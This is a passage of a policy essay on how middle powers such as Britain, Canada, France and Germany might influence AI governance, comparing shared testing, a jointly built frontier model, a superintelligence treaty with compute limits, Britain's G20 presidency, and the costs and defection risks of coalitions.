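The participants in Ottawa wanted middle powers to create an authority, independent of the United States and China, to oversee AI companies. The four countries in Britain's April proposal have much of what such an authority would need. Britain has the testers, Canada has strong AI researchers, and France and Germany bring the EU's legal powers over developers.

Britain and Canada cannot force a developer to hand over a model, but they could pass laws that accept the same tests and reports as the EU's code of practice, so that companies would not have to prepare separate paperwork for each jurisdiction. The two countries would add about 110 million people to the EU's market of 450 million. A developer would then lose more by staying out of the combined market, and a government that wanted to enforce the rules would be less likely to face American retaliation alone.

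To match Britain's spending on its AI Security Institute as a share of GDP, Germany would pay about €100 million a year and France about €67 million, which are small sums by the standards of AI.

Newman (2026) objects in *The table Carney wants a seat at?* that private firms, not states, are writing the rules of the AI era. This is a good argument against spending years on declarations between governments, but a weaker one against rules for selling a product, because those apply to the firms directly.

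### A jointly built frontier model

*Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, makes the economic case for building a model together. Training a model, like writing a book, has a large fixed cost that does not depend on the number of users. Running it, like printing copies, costs more as use grows. Countries could therefore share the cost of training and each run the finished model on their own computers. The article puts training costs at hundreds of millions of dollars today and several billion within a few years.

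Members could also train a model together without pooling their data. In federated learning, each national computing centre trains on its own data and shares only the resulting changes to the model. France's public computing agency and the University of Bristol are working on such methods.

Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. This overstates the available talent because it includes people who were born in Canada or France and now work in California, whom the project would have to lure back. The shortage of computing power is harder to solve. American firms control nearly three-quarters of the world's AI computing power, and Europe has about 5 percent. The EU has committed more than €20 billion to AI computing, about 8 percent of a single year's private investment in American AI. The plans include five sites with over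 100,000 specialised chips each by 2027.

In *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, Leicht estimates that a joint frontier effort by allied democracies would cost about $500 billion over four years, much more than training alone. At $125 billion a year, that is 44 percent of what private investors put into American AI in 2025, and about 0.6 percent of the combined GDP of the G7 countries other than the United States. Those countries could afford it, but they would be betting on a project that may never catch up, and governments have announced nothing near that scale. Companies have taken a small step, and Euronews' *Eight European groups agree in Paris to collaborate* (2026) reports an agreement to work together on AI.

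The usual precedents for a joint model are Airbus and CERN, the European physics laboratory. Another precedent, the international fusion project ITER, is many years late, and a delay like that would make a joint AI project fail because models go out of date within months. A joint model would reduce dependence on American models, but it would still be trained on processors that American companies design and the US government can withhold.

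The project would do little for safety unless its members gave it stricter rules than its rivals have. It might also add another competitor to the AI race. Its main value for safety would be indirect, since members that did not depend on American models could regulate them more easily.

### A treaty on superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty to delay, possibly for decades, the creation of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that thinks superintelligence built with current methods would probably end in human extinction. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about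 six months. If both countries stopped, they estimate that someone else would catch up within a couple of years, so every country would have to join.

The draft bans any training that uses more than 10^24 computing operations and requires approval and monitoring above 10^22. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the hardware in a monitored facility. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory onwards.

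The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much computing as the limit allows, and Epoch AI roughly estimates that GPT-5 took about 66 times as much. But if algorithms become five times more efficient each year, a developer could train a model as capable as GPT-5 under the limit by early 2028. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to restrict research on algorithms, which is much harder to detect than a warehouse full of chips.

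Middle powers would have little say at first. The United States and China would form the executive council, which could later admit states with particular leverage over AI development. Reluctant countries could face sanctions. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would have the best claim to a seat, because nobody can track every new chip without the countries that make the chips and the machines used to make them. France would probably have to stop Mistral from training large new models.

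Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for such an agreement does not exist. They also list its drawbacks, including lost benefits from better AI, the end of the American lead and a risk that inspections will leak secrets.

Conjecture, an AI company, and ControlAI, a campaign group, published a plan in which middle powers would push the great powers into restraint. Leicht describes it as including a threat to sabotage an ally's critical digital infrastructure. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* offers a related reason for such drastic action, predicting that once AI does most AI research, the leader's advantage can only grow. On that view, weaker states lose leverage every year, so they should use it early.

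Leicht credits the plan with being honest about what it would take to coerce the great powers, but objects that it has no way to back out and that any member would gain a lot by defecting. Most of the countries involved also depend on the United States for their defence, and a state that threatened sabotage could not credibly act as a neutral inspector of the treaty it wanted.

### Britain's G20 presidency

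*How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) argued for Chatham House in December 2026 that Britain should use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek global guardrails against loss of control, and that it needs the support of the United States and China. Burnham seems to agree. On the day of the Paris Call, he said that AI would be at the top of the G20 agenda and that Britain would advance work on international standards (10 Downing Street, *PM call with President Macron of France*, 2026). G20 leaders will meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027. *媒体：2027年G20峰会主题将是制定人工智能全球标准* (2026), a summary by the Russian state agency Sputnik of an article in The Economist, reports that Britain hopes to use its AI Security Institute's research to mediate between Washington and Beijing. Burnham admitted that controls acceptable to both would not be easy to devise.

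The G20 has an advantage over the network of AI safety institutes and the G7 because China belongs to it. It has also acted quickly in a crisis, as in 2009, when Gordon Brown used Britain's chairmanship to help contain the global recession. But it works by consensus, and Rogers (2026), in *Britain's chairing of the G20 should start with the Commonwealth*, points out that the Trump administration has shown disdain for the forum, boycotted its 2025 summit in South Africa and prefers deals that run through Washington.

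Britain is also a less natural go-between than Singapore. It is an American ally, and its testers depend on American companies for access to models. Beijing could reasonably wonder whether Britain would share findings about a Chinese model with the United States.

The two governments may not want a mediator, since they were already discussing AI directly before their leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Gideon Rachman, in The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026), judged that the summit achieved nothing significant. This could mean that the direct talks need help, or that neither side was ready to agree on anything. Either way, the delay is a problem because models' hacking abilities could multiply several times before the Manchester summit. Britain could use the Geneva AI summit in June to settle the technical parts first, such as what counts as a serious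 incident.

### Leicht's case against outside pressure

Leicht thinks that safety advocates have misunderstood the role of middle powers. Most of their proposals try to change how American and Chinese companies develop AI, and he expects that to fail, partly because of his doubts about EU enforcement. He also sees no future for UN "red lines", limits on AI that campaigners wanted states to agree on. Supporters reply that the text would be ready when politicians finally took the issue seriously, but Leicht expects no American government to accept it.

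Leicht also thinks that trying to constrain the United States from abroad does damage. American safety advocates now have to defend themselves against the charge of importing European regulation. When campaigners announce this aim, they provoke resistance to treaties that might otherwise have passed quietly. They also lose standing at home, because they ask their governments to use scarce influence on a benefit for the whole world. Many have hesitated to support European data centres and models for fear of adding a competitor to the race, which looks to Leicht like working against their own countries.

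Working on a coalition would also take people away from other work. The safety movement has few skilled staff and limited money, and Leicht wants it to work on how middle powers cope with AI instead. Criminals may first attack rich countries whose governments are unprepared, so better defences there are urgent. Economic decline could be worse for a middle power than for the United States. If AI moves income from workers to American companies, the United States can tax those companies, while a country like Portugal largely cannot. Badly prepared states could also make the world less stable, for example if one of them attacked a rival while it had a temporary lead in military AI. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) adds the more hopeful aim of middle powers leading in putting frontier AI to good use in their governments and economies.

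Leicht thinks middle powers might still one day affect how others develop AI if they became strong by pursuing their own interests.

One reply from supporters of a coalition concerns verification. The Astralis Foundation argues that middle powers can evaluate models independently and act as neutral parties when rivals need to check an agreement. Leicht's objections to pressure hardly apply here, because the rivals would be inviting middle powers to help. But the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives special weight to American and Chinese efforts to verify compliance for themselves, so the rivals may not trust anyone else to do it.

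Talent is another possible source of influence. One speaker in Ottawa said that staff at American developers want middle powers to step in. If so, those staff could bring their expertise to foreign institutes, but their support would not determine what their companies release.

The supply-chain argument is stronger, because Leicht partly accepts it. He says that states with important positions in chipmaking have leverage, though using it would be economically suicidal. That is true of a total cut-off, but much less true of using it to back a small request, such as one for incident reports.

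The best reply comes from Britain's testers, who got American companies to fix weaknesses without a threat or a treaty. Testing also helps at home, because a government cannot prepare hospitals for AI-assisted attacks without knowing what the models can do. It therefore forces less of a choice between influence abroad and resilience at home than treaties do. Leicht seems right that campaigns to force American restraint are a poor use of effort, but his argument is much weaker against shared testing and incident reporting. He and Yoshua Bengio both advise the Astralis fund, which pays both for building leverage and for using it to make AI safer.

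### Four possible futures

Which proposal makes sense also depends on how the technology develops. Winter-Levy and two co-authors at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, sort the possibilities by the speed of frontier progress and the size of the frontier premium (the best models' lead over cheaper ones).

| Scenario | Speed | Gap | Which proposals hold up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | Supply leverage, and a treaty if Washington becomes alarmed |
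| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | A joint model, and testing skill that earns access |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Defences at home and incident alerts |
| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Shared market rules and rapid adoption |

In Chokepoint World, a few companies pull far ahead because enormous computing power drives progress and because they stop rivals from training cheaper models on their output. American export controls help them keep the lead. Washington then has a reason and the means to restrict the best systems, as in June 2026. Winter-Levy thinks some middle powers' best hope would be a position in the supply chain that makes Washington reluctant to cut them off. Testing institutes would still be useful, but only if they were given access to the systems.

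A joint model is most valuable when the gap is large, but it is feasible only if progress is slow enough for a newcomer to catch up. The Tiered Access world meets both conditions. If the gap were small, the coalition would spend heavily to get something that anyone could download.

If the gap is small and progress is fast, dangerous abilities spread quickly to models that nobody can recall. Limiting one company's release then achieves little, and a treaty would need to cover many more developers. Shared testing would still help defenders know what to expect. Some form of shared testing is useful in all four worlds, which is the strongest argument for starting with it.

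The two variables also affect each other. For example, Chinese models lag American ones by seven months. If hacking ability doubles every eight months, that lag makes the leader 1.8 times as capable at hacking, but if it doubles every 4.7 months, the leader is 2.8 times as capable. The same lag produces a bigger gap as progress speeds up, so middle powers could end up in Chokepoint World even if the followers don't slow down.

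Winter-Levy concludes that supply-chain leverage is valuable in almost every future, and most valuable in those where AI threatens middle powers most. But a state that has secured its own access may have less reason to press for safety.

### Who would pay, and who would leave

Britain and the European Commission would be enough to form a useful core for shared testing. Everyone benefits from the results and extra members cost little, so one willing government can keep the testing going even if others don't contribute, and Britain is already doing so. The Commission would give the group legal power over developers. For some tests, the two would need speakers of other languages.

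A joint model needs several rich members, and Washington could break up the group. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model costs 100 a year and is worth 30 a year to each of five countries. Each pays 20 and gains 10. Washington then offers one country guaranteed access to American models if it leaves. The country values that access at 15, more than it gains by staying, so it leaves. The remaining four now pay 25 each and gain only 5, so an offer worth 6 is enough to tempt the next. The last three would have to pay 33 each, more than the model is worth to them, so the project ends. With no rival model, Washington then has little reason to keep its promises to the countries that left.

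Paying in advance makes this less likely. If all five had already paid for the year and could not get their money back, a member would compare 30 with 15 and stay. A joint project should therefore collect several years of funding at the start and deny the finished model to any member that quits.

Middle powers can be tempted to make separate deals, as Britain was in June when it lobbied for its own exemption. Japan and South Korea, which rely on American protection, would be tempted too. Some analysts also recommend versions of such a deal. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) lists aligning with one of the superpowers among four sensible strategies. Forethought proposes that middle powers help the United States beat China in return for guaranteed continued access to frontier AI, but admits that this guarantee is hard to secure.

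Leicht has more recently proposed that Europe combine its industrial data and expertise with American frontier models. In *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026), the economist Cristina Caffarra replied that this would only deepen Europe's dependence. The terms of such deals depend largely on whether countries negotiate them together. Five governments that ask for the same guarantee could insist that cutting off one would count as cutting off all. A government that signs alone gets whatever Washington offers, as Carney warned at Davos.

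Of these proposals, a treaty on superintelligence needs the most members to work. It would have to include both great powers, the four main chip-supplying states and eventually any country that could host a large data centre. Middle powers cannot start one alone, but they can prepare for it cheaply by funding research on how to inspect chips. Few governments have reason to fund this research before Washington and Beijing show interest, so for now it depends on private foundations.
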